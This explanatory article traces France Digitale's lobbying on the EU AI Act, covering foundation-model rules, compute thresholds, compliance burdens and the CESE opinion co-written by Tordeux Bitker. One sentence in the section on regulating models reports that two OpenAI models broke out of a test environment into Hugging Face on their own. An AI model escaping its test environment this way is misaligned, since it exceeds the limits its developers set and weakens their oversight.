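# Marianne Tordeux Bitker and French startup lobbying on the EU AI Act

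## Who is Marianne Tordeux Bitker, and for whom did she speak?

Marianne Tordeux Bitker is a French public affairs specialist and former lawyer. As director of public affairs at France Digitale, an association of startups and venture capital investors, she represented startups while the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence. France Digitale opposed heavy obligations on foundation models, the large AI models that companies can adapt to many tasks, and warned that compliance costs would hurt small European firms most. Until April 2026 she also sat on France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an assembly of trade unions, employers, associations and other civil society bodies that advises the government and parliament.

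The two roles are somewhat in tension. In January 2025 she put her name to a CESE opinion on AI that is much more supportive of regulation than a startup lobby's papers tend to be. Several of her colleagues also spoke for France Digitale on AI, so the association's statements are not necessarily hers.

### The AI Act, from proposal to law

The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It based a company's duties on an AI system's purpose rather than its underlying technique, and the final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, keeps that design. The law bans a few practices, including social scoring. The next tier covers high-risk systems, whose uses can seriously affect a person's safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, or AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device.

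Most of the duties for a high-risk system belong to the provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The provider has to manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law, and add the CE marking to show that it passed. The deployer, a company or public body that uses the system in its own work, has lighter duties. Transparency rules apply to chatbots and synthetic images so that people know when they are dealing with a machine or its output. The law adds few or no obligations for most other AI, such as spam filters.

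This scheme was a rather poor fit for models without a single purpose. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the draft was already well advanced, and the negotiators had to decide how to handle the models behind such products. The final Act covers them in a separate chapter on "general-purpose AI models", its term for roughly what the negotiators had called foundation models. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because the law treats those models as a source of systemic risk. France Digitale's best-known fight was over that chapter.

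Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, each amended the Commission's text separately. They reconciled their versions in a trilogue, a closed negotiation in which a few representatives of each institution trade concessions with the Commission present. Both institutions must then vote on the result, but they rarely reopen it. A national association therefore has the most to gain from lobbying before and during the trilogue, and its own government is the obvious one to lobby because it has a seat in the Council.

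| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, and the trilogue opens |
| 8 December 2023 | The negotiators reach a political agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |

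The duties start in stages after that last date. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed some and simplified others.

### Her posts and her colleagues

Tordeux Bitker was in her post by the time of the trilogue. On 5 April 2023 CESE published a hearing with her about the "service economy", in which firms sell the use of a product instead of the product itself, and CESE's *Marianne Tordeux-Bitker (France Digitale)* (2023) gives her title as director of public affairs. How much earlier she started is unclear. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2021) records a hearing with France Digitale on 25 February 2021, two months before the Commission's proposal, when Nicolas Brien was the association's director general. Crediting her with the association's first reactions to the draft would require a document that carries her name.

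According to CESE's *Marianne Tordeux Bitker*, her profile on the council's website, her employer, France Digitale, designated her to the advisory assembly for the 2021–2026 term, in the category for social and territorial cohesion and associations. The profile gives 25 April 2026 as the end of her mandate but has no start date for her. She was serving by October 2023, when the council published its annual report on the state of France, which covered inequality, purchasing power and "eco-anxiety" and for which she was a rapporteur. She also belonged to the council's committee on the economy and finance.

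Tordeux Bitker has most likely left France Digitale, though none of the pages cited here announces a departure. The last dated source that places her there is CESE's *La contribution de la société civile au Sommet pour l'action*, of 14 January 2025. The undated staff list in France Digitale's *Who are we?* doesn't include her and lists no public affairs director. The work is divided among a lead for French institutional relations, a public and regulatory affairs manager, a European affairs coordinator and a regulatory affairs officer. CESE's *Maya Noël* confirms that the association's seat in the assembly has also passed to its chief executive, Maya Noël, for 2026–2031.

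Noël is the association's most visible representative and answers for it before parliament. Agata Hidalgo voiced much of its position on the AI Act during the negotiations. Thomas Barreau is the fourth person linked to its work on AI, and his role is the hardest to determine. Neither he nor Hidalgo is on the current staff list. As director of public affairs, Tordeux Bitker was responsible for the association's dealings with public authorities, so it is reasonable to associate her with its general position, but not to attribute to her everything Hidalgo or Noël told journalists.

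### What France Digitale is

France Digitale was founded in 2012 with two presidents, one to represent investors and the other entrepreneurs. Opinions Libres' *Que peut donner France Digitale*, a blog post on the launch, gives this split as the reason for the dual presidency, an arrangement described there as usually shaky. The first presidents were Marie Ekeland, of the venture firm Elaia Partners, and Marc Ménasé, of the company Meninvest. An early activity report by France Digitale describes the same parity throughout its governing bodies, with half the seats held by entrepreneurs and half by venture capitalists.

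According to France Digitale, its members still elect a board of six entrepreneurs and six investors, with Frédéric Mazzella of the ride-sharing company BlaBlaCar and Benoist Grossmann of the investment firm Eurazeo as co-presidents. A few officers and advisers sit alongside the twelve, including Yann Lechelle, co-founder of the software company Probabl, as expert on AI and sovereignty.

Noël testified under oath on 16 April 2026 before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 29* (2026), she said the non-profit association had more than 2,000 member companies, in fields from cloud computing and robotics to health and AI, all with their headquarters in France or elsewhere in Europe. She said it defends its members' interests before French and European authorities and introduces them to investment funds and to large companies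 that might become customers.

An undated slide deck from the association, *Nous avons une grande mission*, breaks the total down into more than 1,600 startups, 300 scale-ups (startups that have begun to grow fast), 200 investors and 80 incubators and academic bodies. Startups and scale-ups outnumber investors by more than nine to one, but investors hold half the board, so "French startups" only loosely describes the people who steer the association. This need not cause conflict, since a fund makes money when its startups do well.

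The startups do not all want the same thing from an AI law either. A company that trains its own model would like light duties on models, while one that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model may prefer strict duties, because it needs information from the developer to meet its own obligations. France Digitale has to turn these differing interests into one position, and in some sectors it does so through working groups. G_NIUS's *France Digitale*, a page on the French government's digital health portal, describes a health task force whose members draw up common positions on French and European rules and meet public decision-makers.

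Large corporations cannot be members, but they can be partners. In return for their support, the association offers them visibility among its members, according to France Digitale's *To be our partner… but why?* The same page thanks "members of honour" who include executives of the consultancy EY, the bank Rothschild & Co and the steelmaker ArcelorMittal. They also include the head of Bpifrance, the public investment bank, and a senior manager at the Caisse des Dépôts, a state-owned financial institution, so the association has supporters from two public institutions while it lobbies the state. The page has no budget figures, and the share of the association's income that comes from partners remains unknown. Critics of the AI Act lobbying later questioned whom it really represented.

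### The CESE opinion of January 2025

Five months after the AI Act entered into force, CESE adopted an opinion on AI as French civil society's contribution to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Its two rapporteurs were Tordeux Bitker, who sat in a group for social and environmental innovation, and Erik Meyer, a federal secretary of the railway union SUD-Rail, who sat in a group called Social and Ecological Alternatives. They worked with a temporary commission of 29 councillors and 12 citizens from outside the council.

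The remit covered fundamental rights, the environment, Europe's strategic autonomy, jobs, companies, public services, digital exclusion, schools, health and disability. The commission heard more than forty people, including an official of the European AI Office (the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models) and two members of La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group. Two of the entrepreneurs it heard, Lechelle and Axel Dauchez, also appear on France Digitale's board page. *Pour une intelligence artificielle au service de l'intérêt général* (Meyer and Tordeux Bitker, 2025) shows the layers of the AI industry, from chips to applications, in a diagram borrowed from an April 2024 France Digitale study.

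The resulting text is very different from a startup manifesto. Its introduction calls for analysis and democratic control by public authorities and the "social partners" (unions and employers) before anyone develops an AI model, system or infrastructure. This review should cover planetary limits, social progress, economic stakes and fundamental rights. It should also be possible to reverse a deployment that misses its main goals. Some members of the commission wanted a moratorium on AI, but the majority judged that unrealistic on democratic and geopolitical grounds.

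CESE makes thirty-two recommendations. It wants European law to require designers of AI models to explain clearly how their algorithms reach decisions. It also wants better documentation of where training data come from and what biases they may contain, and regular, independent and public external audits under the AI Office. Such audits would go beyond the AI Act, which lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models but sets no schedule of public audits. The council also recommends a legal right to deal with a human instead of a screen when using public services.

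The environmental recommendations would add duties that the AI Act barely covers. CESE calls for environmental and social impact studies before anyone builds a new data centre, publication of data on water use, and a decarbonisation path specific to AI in France's national low-carbon strategy. It backs a "frugal AI" label whose first criterion is proof that a less resource-hungry solution would not have worked.

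The council asks employers to study an AI system's effects and involve staff or their representatives before adopting it. It also wants unions and employers' organisations to negotiate a national agreement on AI across all industries, and it wants the mandatory training of staff representatives to cover AI in every company with at least 300 employees. These demands would lengthen sales cycles for young companies that sell AI tools to employers.

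CESE also recommends measures to help business, including a preference for European suppliers in public purchasing of digital goods and services, more money for breakthrough research, use of competition law against dominant firms, and help for smaller companies that want to adopt AI. It also wants to harmonise business law across the EU, provided this does not weaken existing social or environmental protections. France Digitale already asks for much of this. Noël complained to the Assemblée nationale in 2026 that Europe opens about 80 per cent of its public procurement to foreign suppliers, against about 30 per cent in the United States, and that national rules still fragment the single market. But she attributed Europe's digital weakness first to a lack of home-grown supply, and explicitly not to a shortage of regulation. CESE's recommendations on audits, data centres and workplace consultation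 start from a different diagnosis, which sounds closer to that of Meyer's side.

The assembly adopted the opinion on 14 January 2025 by 102 votes to 10, with 22 abstentions, according to CESE's *Assemblée plénière* (2025). The council's news item from the same day gives 99 votes in favour, but only 102 gives the total of 134 voters in the official record. That record lists the groups' figures without marking them as for or against, so it does not show who the ten opponents were. The opinion is not binding, because CESE is an advisory body.

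The vote made the recommendations the council's position. They are a compromise between unions, employers, environmentalists and others, so they are weak evidence of what Tordeux Bitker would have written alone, and even weaker evidence of what France Digitale wanted. Her own recorded remarks are fewer and more general. In its news item, the council quotes her on two of the opinion's four criteria, rights and the economy, and Meyer on the other two, the environment and work. She calls AI a "political object" that will affect democratic life and amplify biases found in the real world. She also argues that France and Europe can still have companies in the AI value chain, and that they need such companies to create jobs and uphold fundamental rights and the EU's founding values.

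Ten days later she presented the opinion in Rome, at Italy's National Council for Economics and Labour, where she also covered Meyer's topics. According to CESE's *Présentation de l'avis "Pour une intelligence artificielle au service de l'intérêt général"* (2025), she stressed that AI needs a framework that guarantees decent working conditions, and warned that it could further marginalize women, recent graduates and employees in finance and insurance. She was speaking as the council's rapporteur, but rapporteurs can choose which points to emphasize, and she argued for rules on how employers use AI even though she was a public affairs director from the startup world.

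## What did France Digitale want for foundation models, and what did it get?

France Digitale asked lawmakers to regulate particular uses of AI and not to write new rules for the foundation models behind them. Rules on how employers use AI are compatible with that position. The AI Act did include rules for foundation models, but they are lighter than Parliament wanted, and the heaviest duties apply to only a few companies.

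### How models got their own chapter

The Commission's draft of April 2021 did not specifically address general-purpose AI, and the Council made the first attempts to fill the gap. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) traced these attempts through three presidencies, the six-month turns in which member states chair the Council. In 2021, Slovenia proposed that general-purpose AI should fall under the Act only when a company marketed or used it for a purpose the Act already covered. Under the French presidency, in the first half of 2022, obligations were added to the text for general-purpose AI that might be used in a high-risk system. The Czech presidency went further, proposing that such AI meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. France therefore chaired the Council when it moved away from a purely use-based law, less than two years before the French government demanded a return to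 one.

On 13 March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, a group of European startup and AI associations published a joint statement with four demands. Adigital's copy, *European startup and AI associations call for an AI Act* (2023), lists only two contacts, both from France Digitale: Agata Hidalgo and Thomas Barreau, its AI regulation manager. France Digitale therefore probably coordinated the text, although Tordeux Bitker's name is not on it. Three of the demands concerned high-risk systems, test schemes and governance. In the fourth, the associations asked policymakers not to add provisions for every new application that attracts public attention, citing ChatGPT as an example. They argued that the Commission's draft already contained obligations for generative AI and that lawmakers should build on those "rather than creating new ones".

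It is unclear which obligations the associations meant. The Commission's draft had transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes, and its high-risk rules would have covered a recruitment tool built on ChatGPT, but neither set of rules put any duty on a developer for the model itself. Building on existing provisions would in practice have left the models themselves unregulated. The associations also took the Commission's draft as their baseline, although the Council had agreed a stricter text three months earlier.

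Parliament's position of June 2023 went against the associations' request. It included a new Article 28b, which introduced the term "foundation model" into the text and gave developers a list of obligations regardless of how the model would be used. Six days later the associations published a second statement. France Digitale's announcement of it, *For an AI Act promoting responsible AI Innovation in Europe*, welcomed the progress made on startups and small firms, and asked for a balance between protecting users and letting startups compete globally. The announcement refers to the "swift rise of certain AI systems" but doesn't mention foundation models, so it is poor evidence of whether the associations had softened their view.

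By late October a compromise looked close. According to Taylor Wessing, Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules and accepted a tiered system, with the strictest duties for the most powerful models, which mostly came from outside Europe. Spain, which then held the presidency, circulated a draft on 5 November that would have required all developers to document their models and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have had to assess systemic risks and undergo audits.

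Four days later the talks broke down. In a Council working group, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules on foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Taylor Wessing attributes the reversal to pressure from national AI companies, mainly Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" in a joint paper on 18 November, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* describes. Developers would have followed a code of conduct and published a technical sheet for each model, with its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would have drawn up guidelines, and authorities could have imposed sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code. The proposal was close to what the startup associations had asked for in March, with some compulsory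 disclosure added, but the resemblance does not show that France Digitale influenced it.

The next day, the Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers, replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", and added non-binding codes of practice to help developers comply. Its text did not mention sanctions. The political agreement of 8 December followed the same structure. Meyer (2023) reported in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* that developers of all such models would have to supply technical documentation and a detailed summary of the training content. Those whose models posed systemic risks would also have to follow cybersecurity rules and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Fully open-source models would face lighter requirements. The final Act also provides for fines, so the three governments did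 not get the self-regulation they wanted.

### Should the law regulate uses or models?

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, gave the best-known version of the argument for regulating uses in a November 2023 statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Mensch argued that a foundation model has no purpose of its own and is "an engine devoid of usage" until somebody builds it into a product. He said harm comes from the use, so lawmakers should intervene there. He drew a comparison with the programming language C. Criminals can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than regulate the language, and engineers strengthen the networks. Mensch considered a language model only a more abstract way to program a computer, and saw nothing in its behaviour that calls for a different legal framework. He concluded that the law should cover applications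 and leave models out.

France, Germany and Italy used the same reasoning in their paper, placing the risks in applications "rather than in the technology itself". The developers also argued that American and Chinese competitors were already ahead in money, data and computing power, and that European companies could not take on extra duties while trying to catch up.

The first premise is fair but limited. One model can summarize the minutes of a meeting or rank job applicants, and only the second use belongs in a high-risk category. The comparison with C is much weaker, because a C compiler translates instructions that a programmer wrote and can read, while a language model's behaviour comes from training that its users did not carry out and usually cannot examine. Mensch's own example also weakens the comparison, since a language model may write malware on request, which C does not do.

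This difference leads to the main objection, which is that the model's developer is in the best position to find a flaw and could repair it once for everybody. Suppose a small company builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model, and the model tends to rank women lower for technical jobs. As the provider of a high-risk system, the company has to deal with the bias. It can test the results, filter them or switch to another model. It cannot inspect the training data, and it cannot retrain the model if it has access only through an online interface. Every other product built on that model may have the same flaw.

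The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 startups and small companies, was on France Digitale's side of the dispute and made much the same point. It agreed with the three governments that the Act should focus on applications, and it criticized tiers based on computing power. But it noted that most of the companies affected deploy models rather than develop them, and that many are small. Without proper documentation of a model's capabilities, it said, these companies would have to pay for costly compliance work and accept a liability risk they could not manage. Some would give up on the technology, and others would buy from developers rich enough to indemnify their customers, so European developers could lose business because of rules meant to spare them. The association therefore wanted a short, clearly defined list of minimum duties for model developers.

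Customers could demand this information by contract, but a ten-person startup has little leverage over a large AI company. Open models reduce the problem because anyone can test and adapt them, although their training data often remain secret. The objection defeats the strict version of the argument for regulating uses. But it mainly supports duties to document models and share information, so compulsory testing for systemic risk needs a separate justification.

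In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, according to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. No customer had chosen that use, so a law covering only applications would hardly have applied, though the ordinary rules against hacking would.

The downstream objection matters more to some France Digitale members than to others, depending on where they work in the chain that the association mapped in its April 2024 study. A later survey of 253 startups, in Hub France IA's *Les nouveautés 2026* (2026), found a fairly even split between those with their own models or proprietary technology and those that adapt or use existing tools. The startups volunteered the information, and "own models" includes small specialized algorithms, so the share that trains foundation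 models must be far lower. Le Picard (2025), in a study for the French think tank Ifri, argues that Europe's real opportunity lies downstream, in adapting models to particular industries. On that view, getting good information from model developers would help most European startups more than an exemption for the few that compete with those developers.

### The final rules and the compute threshold

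The Act sorts general-purpose models into two main groups and makes an exception for open-source ones. To qualify for the exception, a developer must release the model under a free and open licence and publish its parameters and architecture.

| Model | What its provider must do |
|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation for the authorities; inform companies that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
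| Open-source model without systemic risk | Adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary |
| Model with systemic risk, open-source or not | Meet all the duties in the first row; evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against cyberattacks |

Model providers must give information to companies that build on their models, which addresses much of the German association's complaint. In that respect, the chapter France Digitale opposed probably helps many of its members. Members that build on an exempt open-source model have no right to this information, though they can at least test and modify the model themselves.

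The line between the groups depends first on how much computation was used to train a model. According to *Article 51*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act help site, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and hence systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as an addition or a multiplication).

A common rule of thumb estimates the total as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text from which the model learns. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out the adjustments. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

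6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is 63 per cent of the threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs about 3.8 × 10²⁵, almost four times the threshold, so its provider has the extra duties. The developer of the smaller model could also cross the line without adding a single parameter, by training it on about 24 trillion tokens. The figure measures the effort that went into training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

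The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk when the Act entered into force, and that this might change. It describes the threshold for such models, 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training, as an initial one.

### What Hidalgo and Tordeux Bitker said about it

Hidalgo gave France Digitale's verdict on the Act at a round table in spring 2024, published as LJA Magazine's *IA Act* (2024). After three years of work on it in Paris and Brussels, the association found the result mixed. Hidalgo was satisfied that the law still followed the risk-based approach for systems with specific applications. But for foundation models, she said, lawmakers had abandoned that approach for substantial transparency obligations and vague criteria for systemic risk. She thought a threshold based on computing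 power would not last, and she worried that the Commission could add other criteria later, because companies could not predict what those would be.

Tordeux Bitker made a similar criticism a year later at a panel called *Regulation vs. Attractivity*. It almost certainly took place in June 2025, apparently at VivaTech, the Paris technology fair, since the host mentioned that Emmanuel Macron and Mensch had appeared there two days earlier. The host introduced her as France Digitale's director of public affairs, so she still held the post five months after the CESE vote.

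She argued that regulation has to last, and recalled that twenty years ago a family might have shared one hour of internet access. A lawmaker then could have regulated anyone with unlimited internet, but two years later unlimited access had arrived. She thought society changed because many different kinds of people came online, which no single threshold would have captured. She wanted "tech neutral" rules that can adapt to a changing market.

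The comparison shows well how a fixed threshold becomes outdated. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will cross 10²⁵, just as ordinary households got unlimited internet. It fits less well because the threshold applies to the developers of very large models, not to the people who use them. It also leaves out the opposite failure, in which better training methods produce a highly capable model below the threshold.

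Asked whether Europe needed more digital regulation, Tordeux Bitker said that scrapping the existing laws was impossible and that lawmakers should stop adding to them, let the market grow and then see what was missing. Earlier in the discussion, she had described the AI Act and Europe's data protection law as "pro-citizens", and had counted it as an advantage of a planned French cloud service that its provider would have to comply with both.

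To keep the thresholds from becoming outdated, Article 51(3) of the Act, in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission to amend them by delegated act, a procedure that does not reopen the whole law. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the thresholds. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists what it must consider, starting with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the computation used.

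A company whose model meets the threshold can also contest the model's classification. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the company must prove from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk (summarized in Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The company must also notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

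These replies answer Tordeux Bitker's objection better than they answer Hidalgo's. A threshold that the Commission can revise need not become obsolete, but it leaves companies less certain about which rules will apply to them. France Digitale could not have had both a test that adapts to the market and complete predictability. A compute threshold is more predictable than a test based on capabilities, because a company planning a training run can do the calculation above before it starts. A capabilities test would be closer to the actual risk but harder to apply in advance.

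### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, which Hidalgo thought respected the risk-based approach, so the model rules, which France Digitale liked least, are in operation first. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

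The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions. The AI Office expects providers to have signed the code of practice or to comply with its three chapters in some other way. The code is voluntary, like the one the Commission proposed in November 2023, but the underlying duties are binding. OpenAI is among the companies that have publicly explained how they follow the code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* shortly before enforcement began.

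So far the Commission's public warnings have concerned large American developers. Asked on 11 September about incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers had to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and it has faced criticism over the pace of enforcement.

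Startups that build on other companies' models can also now complain to the AI Office through a reporting channel, described as covering a developer's failures on technical documentation, copyright policy and cybersecurity. They still cannot repair a faulty model themselves, but they can ask the regulator to look into it.

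## How heavy is the AI Act's burden on startups?

A startup that builds its product on another company's model avoids most of the rules on models, but it may still have to do a lot to comply if the product is a high-risk system. When the member states approved the text on 2 February 2024, Tordeux Bitker called the decision "bitter-sweet". In France Digitale's *AI Act compliance* (2024), she granted that the law responds to a major challenge of transparency and ethics. But she feared it would create "additional regulatory barriers that will benefit American and Chinese competition" and leave Europe with fewer chances to build AI champions.

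American and Chinese companies have to follow the same rules when they sell in the EU. Hidalgo herself said at the 2024 round table in LJA Magazine that an Australian company wanting to avoid the Act would have to give up a market of 450 million people. The argument therefore has to be about company size. Some compliance costs are about the same whatever a company earns, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue.

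Suppose a company pays Q for company-wide procedures and S for each of its k high-risk systems, and has revenue R. Compliance then takes

(Q + kS) / R

of its revenue. To use invented figures, a startup with one system, revenue of €1 million, Q of €80,000 and S of €40,000 would spend 12 per cent. A corporation with twenty such systems, revenue of €1 billion and company-wide costs ten times higher would spend €1.6 million, or 0.16 per cent. The large company pays far more in total and barely notices. The mechanism is real, but how much it matters depends on the actual costs and on how many startups sell high-risk systems at all.

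### From classification to CE marking

France Digitale published a compliance guide in February 2024 with the consultancy Wavestone and the law firm Gide. The guide lists Tordeux Bitker, Hidalgo and Barreau among its contributors. Wavestone's *AI Act* (2024) is based on the compromise text of January 2024 and follows a fictional company, TechInnovate, that wants to sell software for screening job applicants. The software analyses CVs, runs automated interviews and then processes the feedback.

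The company first has to list its AI systems and classify each one. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, so a screening tool is normally high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems from this classification if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or rights and do not substantially influence a decision. These include systems that carry out a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, or prepare material for a person to assess. Software that only converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify. TechInnovate's tool would not qualify if it builds profiles of applicants, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

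The company then has to build safeguards into the product. It must identify and reduce the risks to applicants, use relevant training data and check it for bias, and make the system keep records of its operation. Recruiters must be able to understand the output well enough to supervise the tool. The company also has to test the tool's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and declare how accurate it is.

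The company must also prepare technical documentation containing everything listed in Annex IV. It needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for the whole company that covers design, testing, incident reporting, record-keeping and accountability, among other things. Once the AI system passes its conformity assessment, the company must sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE marking, and register itself and the system in an EU database. It must keep the declaration up to date for ten years.

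A hiring tool doesn't need an outside certifier for this. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require one, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI. Other providers assess their own systems, which saves a fee but leaves the startup to decide whether it has done enough. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A startup with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €60,000.

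### The first three demands of March 2023

The European startup associations had asked for a narrower high-risk category almost a year before the guide came out. In the statement Adigital published, they wanted a system to count as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were high-risk. For example, they said that in the courts, a search engine that helps lawyers find past decisions is much less dangerous than an assistant that suggests to a judge how long a prison sentence should be.

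Article 6(3) gives them most of this. Hidalgo called the exemption "une belle victoire" (a fine victory), because earlier versions had put every application in education, law or recruitment in the high-risk category. She said France Digitale had "obtained" it, but the Council's text of December 2022 already excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Hub France IA's *Position paper on general approach of the proposed Artificial intelligence Act* welcomed that clause at the time. The idea therefore can't have come from the March statement, though France Digitale may have lobbied for it earlier or helped to keep it in the law.

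The exemption also removes only part of the burden. A company that relies on it must still document its reasoning, register the system and show its assessment to the authorities on request. The compliance guide warns of "significant legal uncertainty" about the procedure. A cautious startup might do much of the work required for high-risk systems anyway, in case a regulator disagrees with its assessment.

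The associations' second demand was for permanent regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for testing a system before selling it. They wanted authorities with technical and market expertise to run the sandboxes on the same terms across Europe, in a way that suited small firms' resources. Above all, they wanted a company that completed the tests to receive a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators would assume its system met the law unless somebody showed otherwise. The Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, alone or with others, and requires the Commission to write common rules. But it gives the presumption to systems that follow technical standards, not to those that complete sandbox tests, so the associations did not get the part that would have saved a startup the most work.

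In 2024, Hidalgo said sandboxes were wonderful on paper but questioned what they added when the Act already made exceptions for research and development. France Digitale was discussing with the French finance ministry what legal and compliance support a sandbox might offer. An early warning from a regulator that its documentation is inadequate could help a company more than an exemption from rules that don't yet apply.

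The third demand, for a real say in how the law works, was the least met in substance. The associations proposed an Advisory Forum of civil society, business and academia. An independent committee would appoint its members, and the AI Office would have to discuss its opinions. The Act does create an advisory forum, and startups can have seats on it, but the Commission appoints the members and the AI Office has no duty to discuss their recommendations.

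### Who writes the standards?

Hidalgo's sharpest complaint was about the technical standards that turn the Act's general duties into specific tests. European standards bodies write them, and if the EU formally recognises a standard (making it a "harmonised standard"), a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A France Digitale employee spent two years taking part in standards work at the French body Afnor and its European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. Hidalgo said that most small companies could not imagine doing that, and that the best-represented groups were Microsoft and Huawei. She doubted that standards written mainly by large companies would reflect what a startup can manage.

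Julia Apostle, a partner at the law firm Orrick, replied that the Act requires transparent drafting and that several drafts had been open to public consultation. This is a fair answer to a charge of secrecy, but it doesn't help a ten-person company that has nobody free to read the drafts. Hidalgo's complaint fits the fixed-cost argument better than anything else France Digitale said, because large companies can both absorb the cost more easily and influence its size during drafting.

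The standards are also late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. By then they had published one, on quality management systems. Until the others are published, a startup has to interpret the law's general wording itself or pay a lawyer to do it.

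### What is known about the cost?

The compliance guide estimates the cost of TechInnovate's project at about €60,000. This covers an HR expert, a security and data protection expert, three data scientists, a project manager and two days of a lawyer's time. The figure doesn't show what the AI Act costs, because the company is imaginary and the budget includes software development as well as compliance. Two days also looks optimistic for a lawyer to deal with everything described above.

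Hidalgo called certification procedures "very expensive" but gave no price. She said companies in the health sector are used to CE marking, while those that make legal or recruitment software often have no idea how to get it. She also said certification to international ISO standards can occupy one or more employees full-time; one employee is a tenth of the workforce at a ten-person company. But a company that assesses its own hiring tool doesn't necessarily need an ISO certificate, so this staffing burden is probably closer to an upper bound than a typical case.

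Other estimates predate the final law. The Commission published an impact assessment with its draft in 2021, and think tanks argued that year over the cost to small firms. The draft lacked the Article 6(3) exemption, so the estimated totals do not apply to the final Act.

In December 2022, Hub France IA, the German AI Association, the German initiative appliedAI and other partners published a survey on the Act's likely impact, especially on startups, and warned of losses in competitiveness and investment. The survey is weak evidence of the Act's costs, because nobody had yet complied with it and respondents could only report what they expected. The organisations also represent AI companies, which had an interest in lighter rules. Still, expectations matter, because an investor who expects heavy costs may decline to fund a company before it has spent anything on compliance.

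Hub France IA had helped to publish the survey, but its own position paper was less gloomy. The Hub described compliance for high-risk systems as a way to make Europe a trusted third party, and thought that applying the law to foreign companies could give European ones an advantage. Renaud Dupupet, legal director of Siemens Energy, similarly suggested at the 2024 round table that a European label might help to win customers. TechInnovate advertises its CE marking for the same reason. If buyers come to value such a mark, an unknown startup may gain more from it than a famous company would.

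Jeannette Gorzala, vice president of the European AI Forum, which represents AI entrepreneurs, went further, saying after the political agreement of December 2023 that the provisions for smaller companies would "fortify and empower" Europe's AI startups, as Meyer reported. Those provisions include priority access to sandboxes, simplified technical documentation and the lower cap on fines. They reduce paperwork and financial risk, but a small company still has to find and remove bias in its hiring tool, which is likely to take more work than completing the documentation.

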